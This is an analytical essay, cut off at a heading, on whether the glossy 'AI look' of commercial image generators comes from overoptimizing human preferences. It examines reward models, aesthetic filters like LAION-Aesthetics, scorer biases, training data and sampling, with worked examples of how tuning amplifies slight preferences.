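# Whether the glossy look of commercial image generators comes from overoptimizing human preferences

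## What the glossy look is and how an image generator is made

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT Images, Google's Nano Banana, Midjourney, and the FLUX models of the German company Black Forest Labs. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that the company's image models alone produce more than 3 billion pictures a week. Many generated pictures share a style that viewers have learned to recognise and often call the "AI look". Skin is smooth or waxy, colours are strong and bright, the light is dramatic, the background is blurred, and an idealised face sits near the middle of a tidy frame. This glossy look often appears even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

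Developers and researchers disagree about where the glossy look comes from. A common answer is that companies trained their generators too heavily on human preferences, a failure that machine-learning researchers call overoptimization. Evaluating that answer requires knowing what the look consists of and which steps in building a generator could produce it.

### The features of the look

The most detailed descriptions of the glossy look come from guides that teach people to spot generated images. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) sorts the telltale signs in pictures from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly into five groups. Four are mistakes: wrong anatomy, objects that could not work, impossible shadows or reflections, and scenes that clash with culture or history. The fifth, "stylistic artifacts", covers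 most of the glossy look.

The best-known feature is the skin, which the guide describes as waxy, shiny, cartoonish or glossy. It notes that eyes can have an unnatural shine too. Hair often has too much detail, with very soft, fine strands that look windblown when nothing else in the scene does. Sharpness and colour can also vary between parts of one picture, so that a runner, for example, looks pasted onto the street behind her. The guide uses the word "cinematization" for light and mood that make an ordinary subject look as dramatic as a film still.

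Blurred backgrounds are harder to interpret, because portrait lenses also produce them. When Kamali and colleagues forced detail into the smooth background of one portrait, irregular ceiling tiles and misplaced lights appeared. Blur hides what a generator draws badly, so any training that penalizes visible mistakes could increase blur, even if nobody involved likes it.

The guide has less on colour and composition. Developers' usual complaint about colour is oversaturation. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a summary of one developer's report, lists simple symmetric compositions and softened textures as other features of the look.

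Photographers use this style too. Fashion pictures show perfect skin, and plenty of real photographs have cinematic colour, so the guide warns against treating gloss as proof of anything. It also shows that generated pictures need not be glossy. The team started from an image of a boy eating pizza in a park and used differently trained versions of Stable Diffusion to get a 3D render, a smooth photoshoot and something like a phone snapshot.

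We also can't infer from gloss how easily people detect generated pictures. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 50,444 participants tried to tell 450 generated pictures from 149 real photographs. The team had picked the 450 from more than 3,000, keeping only pictures that weren't obviously generated at first glance. This made the test harder, but it probably excluded the glossiest pictures, and we can't use the results to estimate how common the look was.

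### Which generators show it

The look differs from product to product. GPT-Image-1, which OpenAI opened to developers in April 2025, gave many pictures a warm yellow cast. FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs, became known for plastic skin and near-constant shallow focus, which users began to call the "Flux look". Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents a variant built with another company, Krea, as one that "overcomes the oversaturated 'AI look'". These traits may have different causes, so an explanation that fits one product may not fit another.

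By late 2026 OpenAI's newest models seem to have lost much of the glossy look, and Black Forest Labs' probably have too. Midjourney's default is still stylised, and Google's case is unclear. The evidence is mostly company claims and user reports, plus one commercial test. Everypixel, which sells image-generation services, ran the test in August 2026, with thirteen production professionals making 863 blind comparisons across 48 commercial scenes. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports that real photographs won 51.7% of the judgments of photographic plausibility against OpenAI's GPT Image 2, a margin that chance could explain. Because commercial photography is itself polished, this near tie shows that GPT Image 2 can match an advertisement but doesn't show how it handles a request for a snapshot.

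Some users still thought its images looked plastic. *OpenAI全新图像模型mona-lisa-1现身* (钟, 2026) reported that developers who tried an unreleased OpenAI model that same month found its skin texture finer and its light less uniform than GPT Image 2's. In September OpenAI released Images 2.5 and advertised "more natural lighting and richer textures". NVIDIA, a hardware partner for FLUX.2, credits that model's lighting and physics with eliminating the "AI look". Black Forest Labs has since announced FLUX 3.

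Midjourney's 2026 releases are more informative, because the amount of polish went up and down. When Midjourney opened an early version of V8 in March, it told users that the default aesthetics were unfinished and urged them to rely on personalization, a feature that adapts the style to a user's ratings. *Midjourney V8 Prompting* (2026) describes the next version, V8.1, as a step back towards V7 and away from a "hyper-polished V8.0 look". The current default, V8.2, dates from July, and *V8.1 Community Release Notes* (2026) list aesthetic behaviour as the main change. A developer can evidently change a generator's default style a lot within a few months.

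Google's users have a different complaint. TechRadar's *‘Now, almost every image looks flat or cartoonish’* quotes people who thought Nano Banana 2 had got worse by August 2026, though its writer doubted that and noted that Google had announced no update since February. "Cartoonish" fits the glossy look, but "flat" is close to the opposite of its dramatic light.

### How a generator is made

Companies disclose little about how they build commercial image generators. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the training data in broad categories, such as public internet material and data from partners. Smaller developers publish more. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes the full sequence of stages for a 2026 model. Other large generators go through broadly similar stages.

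**Pretraining.** Developers collect captioned images, billions of them in Krea's case, and train a network on them. Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives. During training, random noise is added to each image, and the network learns to remove it using the caption. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes it step by step. This stage produces the base model, which imitates the mix of pictures in its training set. A set full of stock photographs and retouched portraits would therefore make the model somewhat glossy before anyone tuned it.

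**Data filtering.** Before and during pretraining, developers throw out duplicates, broken files and images with poor captions. Many also use an aesthetic predictor (the usual example is LAION-Aesthetics), a network that scores how attractive an image is without using the prompt. A strict cut-off on this score can remove images with grain, motion blur or dull light along with the bad ones.

In **supervised fine-tuning**, the base model trains further on a small set of images that people chose for quality. Krea adds a stage before this one, called midtraining, to ease the change from general to selected material. Because the fine-tuning set is small, the taste of whoever picked it has a large effect, and could add gloss or remove it.

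In **preference tuning**, developers push the generator towards images that people chose over others. One way is to train directly on pairs of images for the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Compared with the model before tuning, training makes the chosen image more likely relative to the rejected one. Any feature that appears more often in chosen images than in rejected ones, including gloss, can become more common in the generator's output.

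The other way to tune on preferences is **reinforcement learning**, which uses a reward model, a network that scores images. The generator makes several pictures for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often combine several rewards. Krea used four, for aesthetics, prompt-following, legible text and freedom from structural errors. The aesthetic reward is the most obvious possible cause of the glossy look, but a reward for avoiding errors might also encourage smooth surfaces and blurred backgrounds, since they contain less detail to get wrong.

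A full diffusion model needs many steps to make a picture. In distillation, developers train a faster copy that reaches a similar result in a few steps. The copy inherits the original's style, and distillation can also lock settings that users could otherwise change.

Users type short prompts, but generators work best with long ones, so many services have a language model rewrite and expand the prompt first. If the rewriter turns "a woman in a café" into a paragraph with golden light and shallow focus, the glossy look appears without any change to the image model. Lee and colleagues had to train their rewriter not to settle into one safe style.

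**Sampling.** The last choices come when the image is generated. Most services use guidance (classifier-free guidance), which exaggerates the difference the prompt makes to the image and can increase contrast and saturation. A service can also generate several candidates and show only the one a reward model scores highest, which applies human preferences without training the generator on them.

### How a reward model learns from choices

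Raters see two images for the same prompt and pick one. The reward model reads the prompt and an image and puts out a single number, r. The usual training rule ties the numbers to the choices as follows:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score wouldn't change the predictions. A larger difference means that people are expected to agree more consistently on which image they prefer. A gap of 0.2 predicts that 55% of choices go to the higher-scoring image, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%.

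The data record which image raters chose, but not why. Suppose newer generators draw better hands and also make glossier pictures. If raters choose these pictures for the hands, the reward model may also learn to give glossy images higher scores.

### What overoptimization means

Developers cannot ask people to judge every output, so they optimise a proxy for human judgment, the score from a reward model. At first the outputs improve by the standard of human judgment. Beyond some point the score keeps rising while the outputs get worse, which is called overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard treatment of this problem.

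To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues needed more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans. It labelled pairs of text answers, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against the small ones and checked the result with the gold one. They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. With d for the distance the outputs had moved from the starting model (technically, the square root of the KL divergence), the gold score R under best-of-n followed

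R = d(α − βd)

where α is the rate of early improvement and β the strength of the effect that eats it up. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls from there. For reinforcement learning the formula was R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. More training comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

These results concern text, and the constants would differ for images. Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits language models tuned directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

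A proxy score can also rise faster than true quality without any overoptimization. If the score equals true quality plus independent random error, and the two have equal variance, then under the simple assumptions Gao and colleagues use, each extra point of score raises true quality by half a point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction, using "overoptimization" only for cases where more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward.

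When people say that generators overoptimize human preferences, they can mean three different things.

*Reward-model error* means that the reward model scores glossy images higher than the raters whose preferences it is meant to predict would. Suppose raters split evenly between a plain and a glossy picture of a woman at a bus stop, but the model predicts that 70% will choose the glossy one. Tuning then adds gloss that the raters don't prefer. Gao and colleagues studied this kind of error. Researchers can check for it by showing the tuned pictures to the same kind of raters and seeing whether they like them less as the model's score rises.

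With *amplified preference*, the reward model is right about what people prefer. They lean slightly towards gloss, say 55 to 45, and tuning turns that lean into a near-universal style. A common form of tuning maximises the score r minus a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the starting model. Ideally, this multiplies the starting probability of each image by exp(r/λ). If the starting model makes plain and glossy pictures equally often, and glossy ones score 0.2 higher, which corresponds to a 55% preference, then 55% of the tuned model's pictures are glossy at λ = 1, 88% at λ = 0.1 and 98% at λ = 0.05. Raters would still choose the glossy picture in 55% of pairs, so their average verdict has improved and Gao's curve has not turned down. But the model has stopped making nearly all the pictures the other 45% would have picked. Whether that counts as overoptimization depends on whether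 variety is part of the standard.

The *rater–user gap* arises earlier, in the raters' choices. What people pick in a quick comparison can differ from what they want when they use an image. Someone who clicks on the brighter of two portraits may want a plain, believable one for a flat listing or a news story. Even if the reward model predicts the clicks perfectly and tuning stops at the best point by the raters' standard, users can still get the wrong pictures. Gao's experiment could not have revealed this gap, because the same gold model supplied the labels and judged the outcome.

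A finding that preference tuning causes the look would not by itself show that anyone overoptimized preferences. Users might want the gloss, and then the score and their satisfaction would rise together. The training pairs might consist mostly of glossy pictures from other generators, and tuning would pass on that bias. Or the look might be a side effect of the method. Lee and colleagues saw direct tuning on pairs lower the probability of the chosen image as well as the rejected one, and the model drifted into visible artifacts. Comparing a generator before and after tuning can locate the stage where gloss enters. Showing overoptimization also requires a separate measure of how well the images match what raters or users want, and that measure must get worse while the score improves.

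The glossy look has three possible explanations. Developers may have tuned their generators to raise preference and aesthetic scores past the point where a higher score meant a better picture. The look may instead come from training data that were already polished and sampling methods that exaggerate the polish. Or companies may supply glossy pictures on purpose because users like them.

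## The view that tuning against preference scores has gone too far

Krea, which developed FLUX.1 Krea with Black Forest Labs, has made the most detailed case that preference scores cause the glossy look. It published a technical report on the model in July 2025, and *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes the report at length. Krea wanted a generator whose pictures didn't look AI-generated, and its researchers first had to explain why other companies' pictures looked that way.

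### Krea's diagnosis

Krea's researchers put part of the blame on neglect. They write that while developers were testing whether a model could make a horse ride an astronaut, fill a wine glass to the brim or spell a word, "the messy genuine look" and the variety of early image models "took a backseat". *FLUX 1 Krea*, a summary of the same report, names GenEval and DPG among the standard tests. These check whether a picture matches the content of the prompt, so a model could pass them even if it made skin look like wax. Neglect can explain why nobody fixed the glossy look, but it doesn't explain what caused it.

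Krea's researchers attribute the glossy look to the models that score images for attractiveness. Common ones include LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2. Krea found LAION-Aesthetics "highly biased towards depicting women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures, and bright images". Its researchers accept using such a scorer to filter out bad training images, but object to using it to choose the best ones, because its biases then pass into the generator even before any preference tuning.

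Many of these scorers are modified versions of CLIP, a network OpenAI trained to measure how well an image matches a text. CLIP takes images of only 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a 1,024 by 1,024 image to that size merges about 21 pixels into one, so pores, stubble and film grain mostly disappear before scoring. Such a scorer can hardly distinguish waxy skin from real skin in a full-length portrait. That would explain why tuning doesn't remove waxy skin, but not why tuning would add it.

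Krea's researchers also object to averaging different people's preferences. They imagine one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. In their view, either person's choices alone would be a good guide for tuning, but merging them gives a preference "not biased enough to make either party happy". *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* summarises the result as a bland compromise that brings back the AI look. Krea's researchers limit this argument to matters of taste. They think a large and varied set of raters helps with anatomy, legible text and following the prompt.

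A compromise between fashion photographs and line drawings could come out glossy because the raters' disagreements cancel out and their shared preferences remain. This could happen even if no rater cares much about gloss. Suppose half the raters choose photographs over drawings 88% of the time, the other half choose drawings 88% of the time, and everyone chooses the brighter of two similar pictures 55% of the time. In the merged data, photographs and drawings each win half their comparisons, so a reward model learns to score them equally. It still learns to score brighter pictures higher, because all the raters lean the same way. Tuning on this reward makes all the pictures brighter without changing the balance of styles.

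Krea kept using preference tuning, but collected choices that followed one artistic direction. *FLUX 1 Krea* reports that overfitting the model to particular styles often worked better. The report's main complaint is therefore that developers tune towards the wrong target.

Sangwu Lee, the lead researcher on Krea 1, came closer to saying that tuning goes too far. Lee answered questions about the release on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, in a thread that the site frontpage reproduces. "ChatGPT images are collapsed to have slight yellow color palette", Lee wrote, while FLUX images always have a "glossy, plastic texture with overly blurry background". Lee compared both to reward hacking in chatbots that have become too nice and chatty. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

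"Collapsed" refers to mode collapse, the loss of variety when a generator keeps returning to a few kinds of output. Lee also said that a completely collapsed generator easily produces perfect anatomy and structure, and that Krea had to find a balance between a stable, boring model and a diverse, unstable one. On this account, developers accept the glossy look to get fewer deformed hands.

Lee was well placed to judge FLUX because Black Forest Labs had given Krea an untuned version to work from, but Lee had no inside access to ChatGPT. TechRadar's *Tired of that yellow tint in ChatGPT images* describes the tint as specific to ChatGPT and mentions several competing theories about its cause. If the tint came from the whole industry's reliance on the same public scorers, other companies' pictures should have it too. The cause is more likely something in OpenAI's own process, which might or might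 not be a reward model.

Lee made a similar argument in a 2026 talk about Krea 2, summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026). For the prompt "burning skull", one slide showed four varied pictures from Krea 2 above four similar orange skulls from an OpenAI model. Each orange skull was acceptable on its own. Lee and colleagues describe the alternative to Krea 2's approach as "a single polished default". The example shows a narrow range, but Krea chose it to promote its own product. A language model that rewrites every short prompt in the same way could also have produced four similar skulls without preference tuning.

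*Generative AI mode collapse* briefly makes the same diagnosis, attributing a severe loss of variety to preference learning and counting "the Midjourney look" as an example. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, seems to have had a similar worry. The *‘Midjourney’ directory*, an annotated list of links, describes one of his posts as being about "the perverse effect of optimizing for user ratings of images". That wording is the directory's, and it doesn't include Holz's reasons.

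### How a slight preference becomes a house style

The 2024 essay *epistemic calibration* explains how gloss could spread even if raters were honest and the reward model accurate. Shops set display televisions to their most vivid settings because a normal screen looks dull next to a brighter one, but a customer who picks the vivid screen may not want every film to look like that. The essay argues that people comparing two generated images choose the brighter, more colourful and more detailed one for the same reason. Nobody asks them whether they want all pictures to look that way. Tuning then creates "attractors", styles that the generator falls back on for almost any prompt.

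How far a small preference can move a generator follows from the rule that tuning ideally multiplies each picture's starting probability by exp(r/λ). The rule comes from weighing a high average score against staying close to the starting model. For a prompt c, the ideal is the distribution p over images x that maximises

(average of r(x,c) under p) − λ · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here r is the reward, λ the strength of the penalty and p_ref the starting model. The KL divergence is the average under p of log(p/p_ref). The whole expression is therefore the average of r − λ log(p/p_ref). Rearranging gives a constant minus λ times the KL divergence between p and a new distribution,

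p*(x|c) ∝ p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(x,c)/λ)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So p* is the best that tuning can do by this standard. Training directly on preference pairs has the same solution in theory, but in practice it may stop well short of it.

Suppose 20% of the base model's pictures for some prompt are glossy, so the odds of gloss are 0.25. Raters prefer glossy pictures by 55 to 45, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.2. Tuning multiplies the odds by exp(0.2/λ). At λ = 0.1, the multiplier is about 7.4 and the glossy share rises to 65%. At λ = 0.05, the multiplier is about 55 and the share rises to 93%.

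This happens even when the reward model makes no errors, and raters only slightly prefer the result. If they compared random pictures from the heavily tuned model and the base model, they would choose the tuned one in only about 54% of pairs. This test would show a small improvement but would not reveal that the style had changed almost completely.

Whether tuning has gone too far depends on what else it achieves. Suppose that 20% of the base model's pictures also have sound hands, that raters choose sound hands over deformed ones 88% of the time (a reward gap of 2), and that hands and gloss are unrelated. The two features then respond very differently to the same tuning:

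| Penalty strength λ | Glossy pictures | Pictures with sound hands |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 36% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 65% | nearly 100% |
| 0.05 | 93% | nearly 100% |

Tuning fixes the hands first, because raters care about them a lot. By λ = 0.25 the hands have almost nothing left to gain, and stronger tuning mostly adds gloss. On this account, tuning has gone too far when developers continue after the improvements people care about have run out. If so, anatomy should improve early in tuning and gloss should appear late. If gloss appears from the start, the preference for it may be stronger than 55 to 45, the reward model may exaggerate it, or the pictures with good hands in the training pairs may already have been glossy. In the last case, no choice of λ would fix the hands without adding gloss.

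Several rounds of tuning have the same effect as a weaker penalty. If developers tune at λ = 0.1, then tune the resulting model again with the same reward, using it as the new starting model, the odds of gloss grow by another factor of 7.4. The share of glossy images rises from 65% to 93%, as if they had halved λ in a single round. *epistemic calibration* attributes attractors to feedback loops in training, but even one round is enough to produce a strong tendency toward gloss from a slight preference for it.

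Selecting pictures after generation adds to this. If a service makes four candidates that differ only in gloss and shows the one with the highest score, it will show a glossy picture whenever at least one of the four is glossy, however slight the preference for gloss. That happens 59% of the time for the untuned model and about 98% of the time for the model tuned at λ = 0.1. Real candidates differ in many other ways, which weakens the effect, but a developer who uses the same score at several stages can still add gloss at each one.

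The essay's evidence supports its argument only weakly. It compares Midjourney v6 with DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI generator that it says was never preference-tuned. DALL-E 2 used colour and contrast more inventively and usually kept to a single subject, while Midjourney filled the frame with detail. The writer acknowledges that the two had different training data and that DALL-E 2 worked directly on pixels, while newer models work on a compressed version of the image. The writer also finds Midjourney's colour flat and uniform, which fits poorly with the claim that people's choices push generators towards vivid colour.

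### Errors and biases in the scorers

A small error in the reward model makes amplification much worse. If raters prefer gloss by 55 to 45 and the reward model predicts 60 to 40, tuning at λ = 0.1 makes about 94% of pictures glossy instead of 65%. Researchers have found several problems with the accuracy of reward models.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, describe a bias that could encourage smooth surfaces and blurred backgrounds. They argue that scorers derived from CLIP, or from a similar network called BLIP, give detailed pictures too little credit. A short prompt covers only a fraction of what a good picture contains. Write T for the information in the prompt, S for the information that the picture shares with it, and E for everything else in the picture. CLIP's score then behaves roughly like

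S / √(T · (S + E))

Once the picture shows everything in the prompt, S can't increase, and extra detail only raises E, which lowers the score. With S and T both at 1, raising E from 3 to 8 cuts the score from 0.5 to 0.33.

To test the scorers, Ba and colleagues started with Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of users' choices between two generated images. For each prompt they added a third image that a newer generator had made from a longer, richer version of the prompt, and they treated this image as the best of the three. CLIP scored it above the user's choice in only 53% of cases, barely better than chance. The figure was 58% for ImageReward, 72% for HPSv2 and 75% for PickScore.

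These figures are less damaging than they look. The ranking rests on the assumption that a richer prompt and a newer generator make a better picture. If the newer generator's pictures were glossy, they might have deserved a low score. The team's own scorer put the third image first 100% of the time, which may mean that it had learned to recognise newer generators' output. PickScore still gave the richer picture the higher score three times out of four, so it has no general bias against detail.

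In a side result more directly relevant to gloss, Ba and colleagues compared generators on a measure based on JPEG compression, which gives smoother pictures lower values. FLUX.1 [dev], the standard open version of FLUX.1, scored 271 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 375. The aesthetic predictor rated the smoother FLUX pictures slightly higher, at 6.44 against 6.31. Two generators are too few to establish a rule, but a developer who relied on that predictor would have had no reason to add texture to FLUX. When the team tuned a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 against HPSv2, the tone of the pictures changed and the detail hardly improved. Tuning against PickScore added detail but distorted the colours.

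Scorers can also contain unintended preferences. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) adjusted only the random noise from which several generators start each picture, to raise the picture's score. Optimising for PickScore increased the rate of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19% on average for female subjects and 7% for male ones. After optimisation for HPS or ImageReward, a classifier labelled the subjects as White in more than 80% of the pictures that had started with Black subjects. The team hadn't retrained the generators, so the scores must have caused these changes. The experiment didn't measure gloss, but it shows that a score developers treat as a measure of general quality can alter features not specified in the prompt.

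Newer scorers are meant to fix some of the older ones' weaknesses. HPSv3, which Ma and colleagues released in August 2025, uses a larger vision–language model in place of CLIP. It was trained on photographs as well as generated pictures, and it models both the average of people's judgments and how much they vary. But it did worst in the broadest test of how scorers handle requests for something unattractive.

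That test comes from *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, a position paper by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026). They took 300 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and used a language model to add two to four qualities that people usually dislike to each one, such as blur, darkness, clashing colours or a mood of loneliness. Ten generators each made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. The scorers then rated both pictures against the rewritten caption. A scorer that measures prompt-following well should give the matching picture the higher score. Another model labelled which picture matched, and its labels agreed closely with people's judgements in a separate check.

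BLIP and CLIP, which had no preference training, gave the matching picture the higher score in 96.5% and 91.3% of pairs. The preference-trained scorers did so less often, with PickScore at 85.1%, ImageReward at 76.2%, HPSv2.1 at 56.5% and HPSv3 at 38.1%. Several of them were built from CLIP or BLIP, so their lower figures can't simply mean that the prompts were too complicated. One prompt described a dim street with a barely visible red bus, in a scene suggesting loneliness and anxiety. HPSv3 gave 11.89 to the picture made from this prompt and 14.56 to the one made from the ordinary caption.

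Emotions showed the same pattern. In a poster at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Guo and colleagues reported that HPSv3 scored a happy face at 14.6 and versions of it edited to look sad, angry or afraid at 12.8, 11.4 and 10.6. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 still scored the happy face higher 81% of the time. Famous paintings also scored low. Munch's *The Scream* received 5.23, while polished generated pictures often get between 10 and 15. The paintings' scores are harder to interpret, because the scorers learned mostly from photographs and generated images.

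These results don't show that HPSv3 misjudges what people like, because the judges in the study decided which picture followed the request, not which one they preferred. People who see a sharp picture and a blurred one may well choose the sharp one, whatever the prompt. HPSv3's low result may therefore reflect an accurate prediction of general taste that overrides what one user asked for. Guo and colleagues warn against calling this behaviour a technical failure, since the scorers do roughly what their developers intended. They argue that a scorer becomes more troublesome as it gets better at predicting general taste.

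The requests in this test were also extreme. HPSv3 might treat a request for ordinary skin in flat daylight quite differently from a request for an ugly picture.

Guo and colleagues then tested generators tuned against such scores. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX.1 [dev] tuned further with ByteDance's DanceGRPO method, using HPSv2.1 to score appearance and CLIP to score the match with the prompt. When asked for an unattractive picture, DanceFlux produced one that fit the request better than its ordinary picture did in only about 36% of cases. To measure conventional quality, they also scored both pictures with HPSv3 against the original caption. Asking for an unattractive picture lowered DanceFlux's score by 1.1 points on average, compared with 3.2 for FLUX.1 [dev] and 4.4 for FLUX.1 Krea.

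The poster also uses prompts about war, pollution, censorship and inequality. By its account, FLUX.1 Krea kept the social criticism in these scenes, while DanceFlux made them look polished. HPSv3 still scored DanceFlux higher in all 20 pairs.

The contrast between DanceFlux and FLUX.1 Krea fits Krea's diagnosis, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Krea began with an untuned model, whereas DanceFlux began with FLUX.1 [dev], which had probably already gone through aesthetic tuning. Guo and colleagues accept that Krea's advantage may come from its starting point or from lighter tuning rather than from its narrower taste. Comparing DanceFlux with FLUX.1 [dev] is fairer because DanceFlux was made by tuning that model further, and the extra tuning clearly made it worse at producing unattractive images on request.

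The evidence from other generators is more mixed. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against PickScore raised the HPSv3 score of its deliberately unattractive pictures from 6.5 to 10.7. But the tuned version was about as likely as the original to make a picture that fitted the request better than its ordinary one. Its pictures still changed in the requested direction, but they stayed prettier than the original's.

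### Whether commercial generators use such scorers

One objection is that a scorer's bias shows only that tuning against it could make images glossy. Anyone can study PickScore or LAION-Aesthetics, but most companies don't disclose which scores they use to tune their generators. OpenAI, Google and Midjourney could all have private reward models without the faults that researchers have found in the public ones, or with different faults.

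Outsiders often have to guess what preference data a company uses. The AI researcher Jim Fan, quoted in Willison (2023), guessed that Midjourney was training on its users' choices of which pictures to upscale (enlarge). He thought this would give Midjourney a signal "exactly aligned with what your user base wants". If he was right, the data came from people choosing pictures for their own prompts, so the gap between what raters prefer and what users want may have been smaller than with paid raters. Some gap would have remained, because users can click on the most striking of several small previews even when another picture would be more useful.

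The objection is a serious problem for the claim that a few public scorers caused the look across the industry. It is a weaker objection to the claim that tuning amplifies a slight preference for gloss, because that can happen with any reward that includes one. A company with its own raters and a more accurate reward model would avoid the particular biases of LAION-Aesthetics but could still end up with a glossy default. But the public scorers' faults would not be evidence about that company. The case that overoptimization caused its glossy look would depend on how strongly its raters preferred gloss and how hard it tuned its model, and companies publish neither.

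Google's Nano Banana shows why it matters to test the products themselves. It followed the unattractive requests better than almost any other generator that Guo and colleagues tried. Its ordinary pictures averaged 12.1 on HPSv3, close to the scores of typical polished generated images, and its unattractive ones averaged 2.7. Guo and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-Image can also make both kinds of picture. However these generators were tuned, they aren't limited to one style as DanceFlux was. A theory of the glossy look in commercial products has to explain why they produce polished images when the prompt leaves the style open, even though they can produce other styles on request.

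## The view that training data and sampling produce the look

When a prompt doesn't specify a style, a generator may use the one most common in its training data. The sampling method can then exaggerate any polish in that data, as can software that rewrites the user's prompt.

### Polished pictures in the training data

The best-documented source of training images is LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.86 billion captioned images that the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. LAION gathered web images that came with alternative text, the hidden description that screen readers and search engines use. *Models All The Way Down*, by Buschek and Thorp, traced about 155 million of the images to Pinterest and 140 million to Shopify, a platform for online shops. Sellers often write alternative text to rank higher in searches, so this method favours product pictures, which tend to have even light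 and a centred subject. Fashion portraits on the web add the perfect skin that Kamali and colleagues noted.

LAION then filtered the collection for attractiveness. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a small model that predicts how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Its input is a CLIP embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that summarises the image. The model multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The weights are the same for every image, so whatever raises a landscape's score tends to raise a passport photo's score too.

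The first version learned from 5,000 rated images. The second learned from 176,000 ratings of AI-generated pictures from a set called Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, 15,000 rated logos, and 250,000 photographs with ratings from the contest website dpchallenge.com. Schuhmann's team also tried more complex networks, some of which predicted the ratings slightly better, but kept the simple one because they thought it ranked the most appealing LAION images highest.

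LAION scored 2.37 billion images with English captions and published subsets with different minimum scores. Stable Diffusion's developers trained the first version on the subset with scores of 5 or higher. The larger the share of images that pass a cut-off, the less the filter can raise the proportion of glossy ones. If a quarter of all images pass, the glossy share can grow at most fourfold, even if every glossy image passes.

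| Minimum score | Images kept | Share kept | Largest possible growth in a feature's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% | 2 times |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% | 4 times |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% | about 200 times |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% | about 3,800 times |

The cut-off at 5 could therefore have raised a style from 10% of the images to at most 40%, and the real effect was probably much smaller. A cut-off at 6.5 could make a rare style dominant. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) report in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that researchers widely use the images above 6.5, the strictest subset, to fine-tune generators.

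Buschek and Thorp mainly criticize the filter for reflecting the tastes of very few people. This is clearly true of the generated pictures. Taylor and colleagues count 294 raters. The 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings, and the typical picture received a single rating. Eighteen people rated the logos. For the contest photographs, Buschek and Thorp looked up the site's 50 most active reviewers. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe, and most were middle-aged photography enthusiasts from small American cities.

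The criticism is weaker for these photographs, which make up about 60% of the images the predictor was trained on. A typical one had about 200 ratings. The site's top 50 reviewers had written about 7.5 million reviews, while the photographs in LAION's training set alone had received about 54 million ratings. If each review was one rating, those 50 people gave at most about 14% of the site's ratings.

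The small number of raters probably matters less to the filter's glossiness than who they were (contest photographers and AI enthusiasts) and the fact that LAION averaged their scores. A few dozen admirers of grainy street photography would have produced the opposite kind of filter. Taylor and colleagues note that the photographs contest voters disagreed on most tended to be unconventional, and that contests with unpleasant themes, such as fear, drew lower scores. Averaging hides the disagreement but preserves the lower scores for unpleasant themes.

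Taylor and colleagues also ran the predictor on about 330,000 works of art. In the WikiArt collection, cityscapes, portraits and landscapes were 39% of all pictures but 73% of those scoring 6.5 or higher. Of the 214 pictures by the French cityscape painter Édouard Cortès, 208 scored that high, compared with 1 of Picasso's 762. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Among LAION's own images, captions that mentioned women were unusually common in the 6.5 subset.

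These results fit the glossy look's idealised portraits and pretty scenery better than its smooth surfaces. Impressionist paintings, with their visible brushwork, had a median score of 5.89, slightly above the 5.87 for Realist ones. The predictor evidently doesn't penalise all rough texture. Krea's finding that it favours overly soft textures might still hold for photographs, and Taylor and colleagues didn't measure smoothness, saturation or blur.

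### Fine-tuning on a few thousand chosen photographs

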